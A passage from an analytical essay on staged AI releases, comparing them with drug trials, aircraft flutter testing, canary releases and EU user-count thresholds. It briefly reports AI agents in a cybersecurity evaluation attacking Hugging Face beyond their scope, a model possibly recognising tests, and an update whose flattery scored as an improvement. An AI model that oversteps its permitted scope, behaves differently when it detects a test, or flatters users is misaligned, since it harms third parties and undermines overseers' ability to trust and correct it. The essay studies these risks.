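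The number of actions is a better measure of exposure for such a system than the number of users. If 1,200 agents each took one action a minute for two days, they would take about 3.5 million actions. The 20 firms in the earlier example sent 840,000 requests in six weeks. A developer with no customers could therefore create more opportunities for failure than a sizeable pilot.

A cap on users also does not limit who can be harmed. When a chatbot gives bad advice, it often harms the user or people nearby. But the agents in OpenAI's evaluation attacked Hugging Face, which was not taking part. One agent with internet access could in principle damage systems that millions of people rely on.

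These incidents don't give a failure rate for ordinary use. A cybersecurity evaluation involves asking a model to attack something, which most customers never do, and developers may remove safeguards to measure what the model can do without them. For the same reasons, internal testing isn't necessarily less dangerous than a public release.

OpenAI has since changed its training as well as its access rules. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, and The Vanguard USA reports that the training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also added monitoring for rule-breaking and made the model check in with the company more often during high-risk work. Doing well in a simulation of a past incident is limited evidence of how the model will behave in a new one, especially if it can recognise the test. Developers can also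 limit how many copies of a model run at once, which systems those copies can reach and what they can do without a person's approval. These limits apply even when nobody outside the company has an account.

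## What medicine, aircraft testing and software show about small trials

Industries outside AI have been trying products out on a small scale for decades, and some have kept count of what their trials missed.

### New drugs after approval

The Hospitalist notes that most of the main trials behind American drug approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. By the rule of three, a side effect that never appears among 1,000 patients could still affect up to about 3 in 1,000. A side effect that takes a year to develop won't appear in a six-month trial.

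Nicholas Downing, a doctor in Boston, and his colleagues examined all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reported that 71 of them (32%) had at least one safety event after approval. The events were 3 withdrawals for safety reasons, 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and 59 FDA safety communications. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, according to Healio (2017).

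Most of the 71 drugs stayed on sale, with stronger warnings or new advice, so these figures don't mean that the trials gave the wrong answer for a third of drugs. Downing also told Brennan that the analysis couldn't show whether the FDA was finding the "right number" of problems, since a drug with no recorded event may be safe or may do harm that nobody has noticed.

The share also depends on what is counted. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs, or 69%, but it included ordinary warnings added to a label. Under Downing's three categories, the number would be at most 12, or 23%. A count of AI models that needed a correction after launch would vary similarly widely, depending on whether it included small changes to a filter.

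### Rofecoxib

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx in the United States in May 1999. Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, told the US Senate in 2004 that about 5,000 patients had taken it in trials before approval, with no sign of extra heart attacks or strokes.

Merck then ran a larger trial, called VIGOR, to see whether rofecoxib was gentler on the stomach than an older painkiller, naproxen. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that it was, with about half as many serious stomach and bowel problems. But 0.5% of the patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*. That is about 20 people compared with 4 if the groups were equal in size.

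Merck's researchers suggested that naproxen had protected the heart, as aspirin does. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether they were right. Kweder explained that arthritis patients without pain relief would have suffered and left the study. In April 2002 the FDA added the heart findings to the label, along with results from a placebo-controlled study of Alzheimer's patients that had found no extra risk at 14 months.

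The APPROVe trial compared rofecoxib with a placebo to test whether the drug could prevent growths in the colon. After 18 months, the rofecoxib group began to have more heart attacks and strokes than the placebo group. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

| Evidence | Patients | Comparison | Heart attacks and related events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials before approval | About 5,000 on rofecoxib | Various | No increase found |
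| VIGOR | 8,076 | Naproxen | Heart attacks in 0.5% against 0.1% |
| APPROVe | 2,586 | Placebo | Heart attacks, strokes and other clots in 3.6% against 2.0% |

APPROVe, the trial that settled the question, gave rofecoxib to only 1,287 people, about a quarter as many as had taken it before approval. Size was probably not the main weakness of the earlier trials. If their 5,000 patients had each taken the drug for six months and had the same underlying risk as APPROVe's patients, about 20 would have had a heart attack, stroke or other clot even if the drug were harmless. An immediate doubling of the risk would have raised that to nearly 40, a difference that a good comparison group should have revealed. But if the extra risk took 18 months to appear, six-month trials would have missed it even with five million patients. VIGOR, whose patients took twice the dose used in APPROVe, suggests that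 the extra risk could appear sooner at a high dose.

The same applies to any AI harm that builds up slowly. Admitting a million users for two weeks won't show a developer whether months of daily conversation with a chatbot leave people more isolated. The model may also change before the harm appears. Merck's rofecoxib tablets were the same in 2004 as in 1999, but Google replaced Gemini 4 Argon in its app seven weeks after announcing it. If a harm took 18 months to appear, the people affected would have used several models by then, and no one could easily tell which had caused it.

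The VIGOR trial had no placebo group, and A/B tests usually have a similar gap because they compare a new model with the previous one. If both models make lonely people lonelier to the same degree, the test will show no difference. Finding that harm requires a comparison with people who don't use a chatbot.

Even after APPROVe had measured the extra risk, the total harm remained uncertain. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* multiplies the trial's 16 extra events per 1,000 patients by the 80 million people who took rofecoxib worldwide, and gets 1.3 million. That is probably too high, because the 16 events came from up to three years of treatment and many people must have taken the drug for much less time. But many real patients had a higher underlying risk than the people in the trial, according to *Cardiovascular safety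 of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*, so the rate per year of treatment could have been higher. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH* (2004), Graham put the number of heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths at nearly 28,000 and called this extremely conservative. At the same Senate hearing, PBS reported, he gave a range of 88,000 to 139,000 Americans. An AI developer that multiplies a pilot's failure rate by its expected number of users is similarly uncertain about how much each person will use the model and how vulnerable they are.

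### Why regulators keep collecting reports

Europe's drug regulator, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), keeps checking the safety of medicines after approval, using reports from patients and doctors, further studies and data from everyday care. EMA's *Pharmacovigilance* explains that by the time of approval, only a fairly small number of carefully selected patients have tried a medicine, for a limited time. Some side effects may appear only after tens or hundreds of thousands of people with different health conditions have taken it.

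Voluntary reports work best for reactions that are rare and striking. A doctor will suspect a painkiller if it turns a patient's skin blue, but has little reason to suspect it when a 70-year-old with arthritis has a heart attack, because many 70-year-olds have heart attacks. The 2026 research on rofecoxib in British records lists this problem among the weaknesses of voluntary reporting, along with an estimate that more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported.

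Researchers can sometimes find harms in population records that individual doctors can't see. *The Tell-Tale Heart* found that hospital stays for heart attacks rose by 18.5% while rofecoxib was on sale and closely tracked prescriptions for it and a similar drug. Stays for appendicitis and pneumonia didn't follow the same pattern. This is only a correlation, and other changes in those years could explain part of it, but it shows the kind of harm that a reporting system can miss.

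Reports about chatbots probably have the same bias. People complained at once when Bing's chatbot became hostile, but someone who has slowly stopped seeing friends may never connect this with a chatbot, let alone report it. Unlike drug companies, AI developers can search their own records of conversations without waiting for a complaint, and they know how many requests they have answered. But their records usually end when the user closes the window. A health insurer can link a prescription to a later hospital stay, as Kaiser Permanente did with the FDA in a study of rofecoxib, but a chatbot's developer rarely learns what happened to the person who asked for advice.

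Drug regulators can also compel companies to keep studying a drug after it is approved. A 2007 law gave the FDA stronger powers over the safety of approved drugs, including new requirements for studies. In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions Before and After the US Food and Drug* (2026), Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues examined 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019. Among drugs that needed a safety action within five years, the median time to the first one fell from 3.1 years to 1.8 after the law took effect. Across all the drugs, though, they found no statistically significant difference in the time to a first action, so the evidence that the law sped up safety actions is mixed. In the AI launches described earlier, the companies mostly decided for themselves what to measure and publish.

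Finding a problem doesn't help patients until somebody acts on it. The FDA received VIGOR's results in June 2000, the label changed 22 months later, and the drug stayed on sale for another 29 months. Graham, who worked on drug safety at the FDA, told the Senate that the new label didn't change how often doctors prescribed the high dose. Kweder defended the agency and credited it with insisting on the long trials that eventually settled the question. For four years, Merck and the FDA had a warning that they could explain away. Widening deployment in stages limits harm only if the developer stops when it sees a warning.

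### Raising an aircraft's speed in steps

Flutter is a vibration in which the air flowing past a wing or tail feeds energy into its bending and twisting, sometimes until the structure breaks. Engineers therefore bring a new aircraft up to full speed gradually, as Kehoe (1995) describes in *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing*.

The pilot holds a steady speed while a device on the aircraft shakes it. Sensors record how quickly the vibration dies away, which gives the damping. Engineers plot the damping at each speed, extend the trend line to the next planned speed, and let the pilot go faster only if the aircraft should still be stable there. Suppose damping is 0.08 at 300 knots, 0.06 at 320 and 0.04 at 340. A straight line through these points reaches zero at 380 knots, where vibrations would no longer die away, so the engineers would stop well below that speed. Tech Briefs describes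 a traditional margin of 15%.

The method has worked when damping fell gradually. In tests of a KC-135 tanker with modified wingtips, the decline gave the engineers enough warning to stop. For an F-16 carrying a particular load of missiles, bombs and fuel tanks, a straight line from lower speeds closely predicted the point of zero damping. The aircraft could safely reach that point because its vibrations stayed limited in size. But Kehoe warns that damping can also collapse within a few knots, and he doubts that the method would give enough warning then. He considers the acceleration from one test speed to the next the most critical part of the test, because nobody is calculating the damping during it. A developer that expands access from 20 firms to the whole public likewise passes through every intermediate level of use without time to study any of them.

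User numbers have no close equivalent of damping. Flying faster puts more force on a wing and moves it closer to failure. Adding a user usually doesn't change the model's answers to everyone else, so the first failure can come before any measurement gets worse.

Harms that depend on many people relying on one system may be easier to anticipate. In the earlier example of the ten hospitals, if one relies on the model and the model stops working, the others can take all its patients and still have 80 free places. If two rely on it, the others are 40 places short. Anyone who knows the number of free places can calculate this margin before an outage. But the margin disappears as soon as a second hospital relies on the model, so a developer that waited for a gradual decline would get no warning.

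The highest elicitation probability in a sample of requests is another possible warning sign, because it can rise towards a dangerous level before the model gives a harmful answer. But a new kind of attack can make it jump, much as an aircraft's damping can collapse between two test speeds.

Kehoe's history also describes flight tests that missed a danger because they did not disturb the aircraft enough. In 1986 engineers tested a small aircraft, the Transavia PL12/T-400, with movements of its controls and whatever turbulence they met, and found no flutter. On a later flight in rough weather, its rudder and tail booms shook violently. In the 1950s, another aircraft flew without trouble when the pilot only kicked the rudder to test it. Small rockets later set off flutter at a speed 5 knots lower, so the aircraft had already been past its limit in the earlier test.

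A small trial with a few polite professionals is a little like a test flight in calm air. Before widening access, developers can deliberately provoke a model, as flight engineers do with an aircraft. If no problems appear, that is stronger evidence than an uneventful trial without such provocation. The comparison is weakest for attackers, because someone who finds a flaw in a model may keep it secret until the launch, while rough weather is no more likely to arrive after testing ends.

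Flight engineers also retest an F-16 when it carries a different combination of weapons and fuel tanks, because the load can change how it vibrates. Similarly, adding a tool or new standing instructions changes an AI model's configuration, so its record from before the change may no longer apply.

### Canary releases

Software engineers often install a new version on a small share of their machines first. They call this share the "canary", after the birds miners carried to detect poisonous gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines the practice as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change, followed by an evaluation. The rest of the service keeps the old version and acts as the control.

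Suppose a service handles a million requests an hour and sends a random 1% of them to a new version. The old version returns an error on one request in 1,000, so engineers should expect about 10 errors an hour from the new version if the error rate hasn't changed. If they see 40, they can withdraw it before it reaches the other 99% of requests. Smaller faults take longer to find. If the new version raises the error rate by a fifth, it will produce about 12 errors an hour, and the engineers would need about 200,000 requests, or about 20 hours, for an 80% chance of noticing the increase.

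Because the split between versions is random, a busy evening or breaking news affects both alike. A limited release to chosen testers usually lacks this comparison, so if testers get poor results one week, the developer can't tell whether the model or something else that week caused them.

A larger canary represents the users better but harms more of them if the version is faulty, as the Google engineer Štěpán Davidovič pointed out in a talk summarised by New Relic. Results in practice are useful but modest. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation app Waze itself estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that users would notice.

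### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers by sending its customers a faulty update to the rules its software uses to recognise attacks. CrowdStrike hadn't tried the update on a small share of machines first.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between rules of this type, which could refer to 21 pieces of information, and the software on each computer, which supplied only 20. CrowdStrike released one such rule in March and three more in April, and all of them accepted any value for the 21st item, so the software never read it. One of the two new rules in July required a specific value, so the software tried to read an item that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases had missed the fault because they also accepted any value for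 the 21st item.

CrowdStrike acknowledged in an earlier review that it had released the July rules partly because previous releases had worked. Those releases had run on customers' computers for months, but none had used the faulty part, so all that use had not tested it. The invented company that raised its cap on prompts made the same mistake when it relied on a record that the old cap had shaped.

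A canary would almost certainly have caught this fault. The crash came soon after the update arrived and didn't depend on anything rare about the computer, so a few dozen machines would have been enough to reveal it. If the update had crashed only one machine in 10,000, a test that small would probably have missed the fault. CrowdStrike now releases new rules to successively larger groups and waits after each step to check for problems. It needed this precaution because the damage took much longer to undo than to cause, with ten days passing before about 99% of its Windows installations were back online.

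*Canary Release* notes that the method is harder to use for software on people's own devices, where the developer has less control. CrowdStrike sent its rules from its own servers and could have released them in stages. A company can do the same with an AI model it hosts, but not with one whose weights it has published.

Canary releases suit faults that a machine can detect. If a computer crashes, it stops sending data, and monitoring software can detect that. But if a chatbot encourages someone to stop taking their medication, the server records a successful response. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update used random assignment, as a good canary release does, but flattery counted as an improvement on its measures of approval.

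A canary also compares two versions among a service's existing users, so it has the same limitation as replayed conversations. A developer opening a model to new people could instead admit them at random from a waiting list and survey both those admitted and those still waiting. The people still waiting would be something like the placebo group that VIGOR lacked, at least for the kind of person who joins a waiting list.

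Random assignment gives less protection against misleading results when attackers can adapt. A developer that tries a new safeguard on 1% of accounts will soon learn whether it blocks legitimate requests. But an attacker whose account has the new safeguard can switch to one that still has the old one. Attacks on the trial accounts will then fall, and the safeguard will look effective even though the attacker has only moved. Once every account has the safeguard, the attacker can no longer avoid it by switching and has a reason to look for a way around it.

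## What experts advise and which laws count users

AI has a much shorter record of trials than medicine or aviation, so expert judgement matters more. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 303 specialists to judge 27 measures that developers of large AI models could take. In August 2024, 76 of them answered. Thirty-one worked in academia, 30 in non-profit organisations and only six in industry.

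One of the 27 measures was deploying powerful models in stages. The experts rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each of four risks. They could also answer "I don't know" or say that the measure wasn't yet technically feasible. The table shows the share who agreed, strongly or somewhat, that staged deployment would help. For comparison, it shows the same figure for "know your customer" (KYC) screening, in which a developer checks who its customers are.

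| Risk | Staging | Staging's place among the 27 | KYC screening | Highest-rated measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical sectors | 59% | 21st | 62% | Incident reporting, 91% |
| Harm to democratic processes | 51% | Joint 13th | 53% | Incident reporting, 72% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 62% | 22nd | 70% | Incident reporting, 91% |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | 58% | Joint 14th | 39% | Model access for vetted outside researchers, 80% |

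Most of the experts thought staging would help, but they had more confidence in many other measures. The eight measures that Uuk and colleagues recommend as priorities include independent audits and risk assessments before deployment, but not staging.

KYC screening controls who uses a model, while staging mainly controls how many people use it at first. More experts backed screening than staging for weapons, where a single user could do great damage, but the reverse was true for bias, which can affect anyone. For the other two risks, support for the two measures differed by only one or two experts.

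On each of the four risks, between 11 and 17 more experts favoured access for vetted outside researchers than favoured staged release. These researchers are also a small group of early users, but their task is to look for faults. The experts may therefore value a small release more for the scrutiny it allows than for the harm it postpones, although the survey had no question comparing the two.

These figures warrant some caution because every expert rated every risk, and only 12 of the 76 specialised in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, a result of 60% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The experts were also told to assume that the law required each measure, that developers carried it out well and that a capable regulator supervised them. Developers mostly ran the staged releases of 2026 themselves,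 on timetables they could change, so experts might have rated those lower.

### Reasons for and against staging

The main reason to release a model in stages is to detect faults early. A few hundred users will find a common fault before millions are exposed to it, as happened when DALL·E 2's first users reported biased images. The developer also disappoints fewer customers if it has to withdraw the model.

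One reason not to rely on staging is that some risks appear only at a large scale. A thousand testers can't show what happens to an election when half the voters ask the same chatbot about the candidates. This may be why staging received its lowest score for democratic processes, though most other measures also scored poorly there.

Attackers can also wait for the wider release, which matters most for weapons and attacks on infrastructure. Staging ranked 22nd and 21st for those risks, behind measures such as capability restrictions, which still apply once everyone has access.

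The last objection is that a first stage with no visible problems can give false assurance. Suppose a pilot has a 90% chance of missing a certain fault, and the developer plans to keep ten people on call after the launch. If the developer keeps only two because the pilot found nothing, the launch may be more dangerous than it would have been without the pilot. The clean result is almost no evidence that the fault is absent, yet most of the people who would have dealt with it are no longer on call. CrowdStrike made a similar mistake when it trusted its July update partly because earlier ones had worked.

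These objections are reasons to keep other precautions even if the first stage reveals no problems. They don't justify skipping that stage, because releasing to everyone at once would expose more people to the same faults. The survey gives developers little help in planning a staged release, because it covered whether staging works but not how large a stage should be, how long it should last or what should happen before the next one.

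The survey also predates the restricted releases of 2026. When the experts answered, the leading models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and no developer had held back a model for months because it was too good at finding software flaws. Some respondents might now rate staged release more highly, having seen defenders use the time to repair software. Others might cite the reported leak of Mythos as a reason for doubt.

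The more recent *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) doesn't settle this. It was published in August 2025, but its 166 experts answered in September and October 2024, only weeks after the first survey. It covered thresholds, meaning points beyond which a developer should take extra precautions. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the experts gave an average of −1.43 to the idea that AI companies alone should set thresholds, and 1.54 to the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set.

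### Who should choose the first users

Conflicts of interest can also influence the choice of testers. Researchers at Stanford University proposed in 2022 that a neutral board, not the developer, should decide who gets early access to a model. A developer has reasons to choose its best customers or people unlikely to embarrass it. Governments also have their own interests, as the dispute over the US administration's approved customers for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

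A board could make a pilot fairer and more informative. If a developer invited 1,000 software engineers, the board might replace half of them with teenagers, people who write in Swahili and people with a history of mental illness, all with suitable protection. The pilot would be no larger, but it would provide some evidence about groups it would otherwise miss.

However, even a perfectly representative group of 1,000 users chosen by a neutral board would miss most harms that affect one person in 100,000. A board would also need time to consider applications, and two of the restricted stages in 2026 lasted only 13 days. A board might have been more useful for Mythos Preview, when organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

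### What the EU AI Act measures

Lawmakers can decide which AI models deserve extra scrutiny based on what a model can do, how many people use it, or both. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Uuk and colleagues summarise this as a risk that stems from a model's high-impact capabilities and can significantly affect the EU market because of the model's reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

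Reach alone doesn't meet that definition. A weak chatbot with 200 million users has reach, but any harm it does wouldn't come from high-impact capabilities.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A model also qualifies if the European Commission decides that it has capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

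The number of users counts under the second route. *Annex XIII* of the EU AI Act lists the criteria the Commission has to consider. Most describe features of the model, such as its benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it can use. But one is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market, which the Act presumes once the model "has been made available to at least 10 000 registered business users" in the Union. Another is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no figure.

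A model that reaches 10,000 business users is presumed to meet one criterion for systemic risk, but this doesn't automatically classify it as having systemic risk. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, which reproduces the Act's explanation of these rules, calls for an overall assessment of all the criteria. By contrast, a model that passes 10²⁵ operations is initially presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which are enough for classification.

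The 10,000 figure counts the businesses that can use the model, whether or not they do, so a developer with 10,000 business customers in Europe could reach it on the first day by offering them all a new model. If the developer opened the model to 20 firms first, as in the running example, it would stay far below the figure until it widened access.

A count of business users is only a rough guide to how many people a model affects. Suppose one developer has 10,000 customers, all self-employed translators, and another has 500 customers whose apps each serve 100,000 people. The first developer's model meets the presumption with 10,000 people using it, while the second's doesn't, although it reaches up to 50 million. The Commission could consider those 50 million under the separate criterion on end-users, if they have been registered and counted. A model that people download and run themselves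 may have no registered users.

These are the terms of the Act as originally published. The EU amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Article 51* page follows the consolidated text of 27 July, with new and amended passages marked. Anyone who needs the exact figures should use that version.

### ChatGPT and the 45 million threshold

The EU's Digital Services Act has a simpler rule for online platforms and search engines. The European Commission can designate a service as "very large", which gives it extra duties, if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reported on 31 August that the Commission had classified ChatGPT as a search engine under this law, making it the first AI chatbot to be designated.

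ChatGPT's reported average was 159 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March 2026, about 3.5 times the threshold, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* reports that this figure covers ChatGPT's search function, so it may not include people who only chat with the model. A company's count therefore depends partly on which of its functions the law covers.

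The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with duties to assess and reduce several risks from ChatGPT, including harm to children, to users' physical and mental well-being, and to elections. The Commission also gains powers to investigate how the service works. The duties cover some of the harms that are hardest to find in a small trial, such as effects on elections or on a small share of vulnerable users.

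But they come late. At least nine months will pass between the end of the period in which ChatGPT averaged 159 million users and OpenAI's deadline to comply. Some models last only weeks, as Gemini 4 Argon did in Google's app, so a law that took nine months to apply to a particular model might apply only after the model was gone. The Digital Services Act avoids this problem because designation applies to the service, so ChatGPT remains designated when OpenAI changes the model behind it.

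Designating services creates a different gap. If 60 companies built separate chatbots on one model and each had a million users in the EU, the model would serve up to 60 million people, but no chatbot would come near the threshold of 45 million. A fault in the model could affect all 60 chatbots at once.

### Counting users or measuring capability

The two EU laws use four measures, only one of which concerns how a developer built the model.

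| Measure | Figure in the law | Effect of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training (EU AI Act) | More than 10²⁵ | Presumption of high-impact capabilities |
| Registered business users in the EU (EU AI Act) | 10,000 | Presumption of high market impact, one of several criteria |
| Registered end-users (EU AI Act) | None | One of several criteria |
| Average monthly users in the EU (Digital Services Act) | 45 million | Designation and extra duties |

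Developers know how much computing they used in training before they release a model, so a law based on that amount can apply before any user is harmed, while a law based on the number of users can't apply until the service has grown. But the amount of computing used in training is the same whether 20 firms or a billion people use the model, so it doesn't show how far any harm would spread.

Rules that count users and rules that measure training each miss cases that the other would catch. In June 2026 Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software flaws, to about 200 organisations. Even if all of them had been European, that was a fiftieth of the AI Act's figure for business users, so a rule that only counted users would not have covered the model. A small, cheap companion app used by 50 million lonely people would fall outside a rule that only measured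 training.

Training compute is also an indirect measure of capability. Schuett and colleagues ran a public consultation alongside their survey, and 25 of its 45 participants called training compute an imperfect proxy for risk. One described it as "an even cruder proxy for risks of large-scale societal harm" than for capability. Fourteen participants expected compute thresholds to become outdated quickly, for instance because developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. More efficient training wouldn't make a threshold of 45 million users outdated.

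In the expert survey, 14 participants proposed thresholds based on where a model is deployed and how many users it reaches, while 19 proposed capability thresholds. The questions were open-ended, so participants who didn't mention users weren't necessarily against counting them. Participants generally agreed that thresholds with different purposes should use different measures, and that no one should judge a model's risk by training compute alone. The AI Act roughly follows this advice, since the Commission can consider a model's number of users and its capabilities together.

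None of the four figures in the table limits growth. A company that reaches 44 million users doesn't have to show that its service is safe before admitting more. Passing a threshold brings more duties and scrutiny, but developers still mostly decide how fast to widen access.

### Limited release in company policies

Developers' own safety policies could fill this gap by stating the conditions for giving more people access. The largest developers have used limited release in three ways in their policies.

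OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework treated restricted access as a safeguard. Limiting a dangerous capability to trusted users could form part of the case for deploying the model. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy treated trusted users mainly as an exception. Anthropic could give them a version with weaker safeguards if other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, provided equivalent assurance. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework required a review of the safety case before a model with certain dangerous capabilities became generally available, which left room for a smaller release before general availability.

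All three companies revise these documents, so the 2025 versions show how they have thought about limited release but may not match their current rules. Their 2026 releases fit the same three roles fairly well, with OpenAI's Daybreak as a safeguard, Anthropic's Mythos as an exception and the restricted stage of Google's Argon as a test.

How a developer should interpret a pilot without incidents depends on the role of the restricted access. If the restriction is the safeguard, a year without incidents is a reason to keep it rather than lift it. If trusted users are exempt from the normal safeguards, their record shows little about how well those safeguards work. Only a limited release designed as a test, with the same safeguards the public will get, provides direct evidence about the next stage.

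Those versions of the three policies set neither a number of users for each stage nor an incident rate below which access could widen. One reason to leave such numbers out is that a rate acceptable for rude replies would be unacceptable for help with a biological weapon. Another is that a company might stop looking for incidents once it was close to its limit. Schuett and colleagues found that 32% of experts neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical, the highest neutral share for any of their 98 statements.

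A numerical rule for mild harms wouldn't be hard to write, though. Suppose a developer is willing to risk at most ten failures of a certain kind in the next stage. If the current stage has no failures, then by the rule of three a stage r times as large could have up to 3r, so the developer could increase use by a factor of about 3.3. If it believed it noticed only half of all failures, the limit would fall to about 1.7. At that rate, growing from 20,000 requests a day from the 20 firms to 100 million from the public would take 17 stages. If each lasted six weeks, the rollout would take almost two years, longer than most of these models stay in use.
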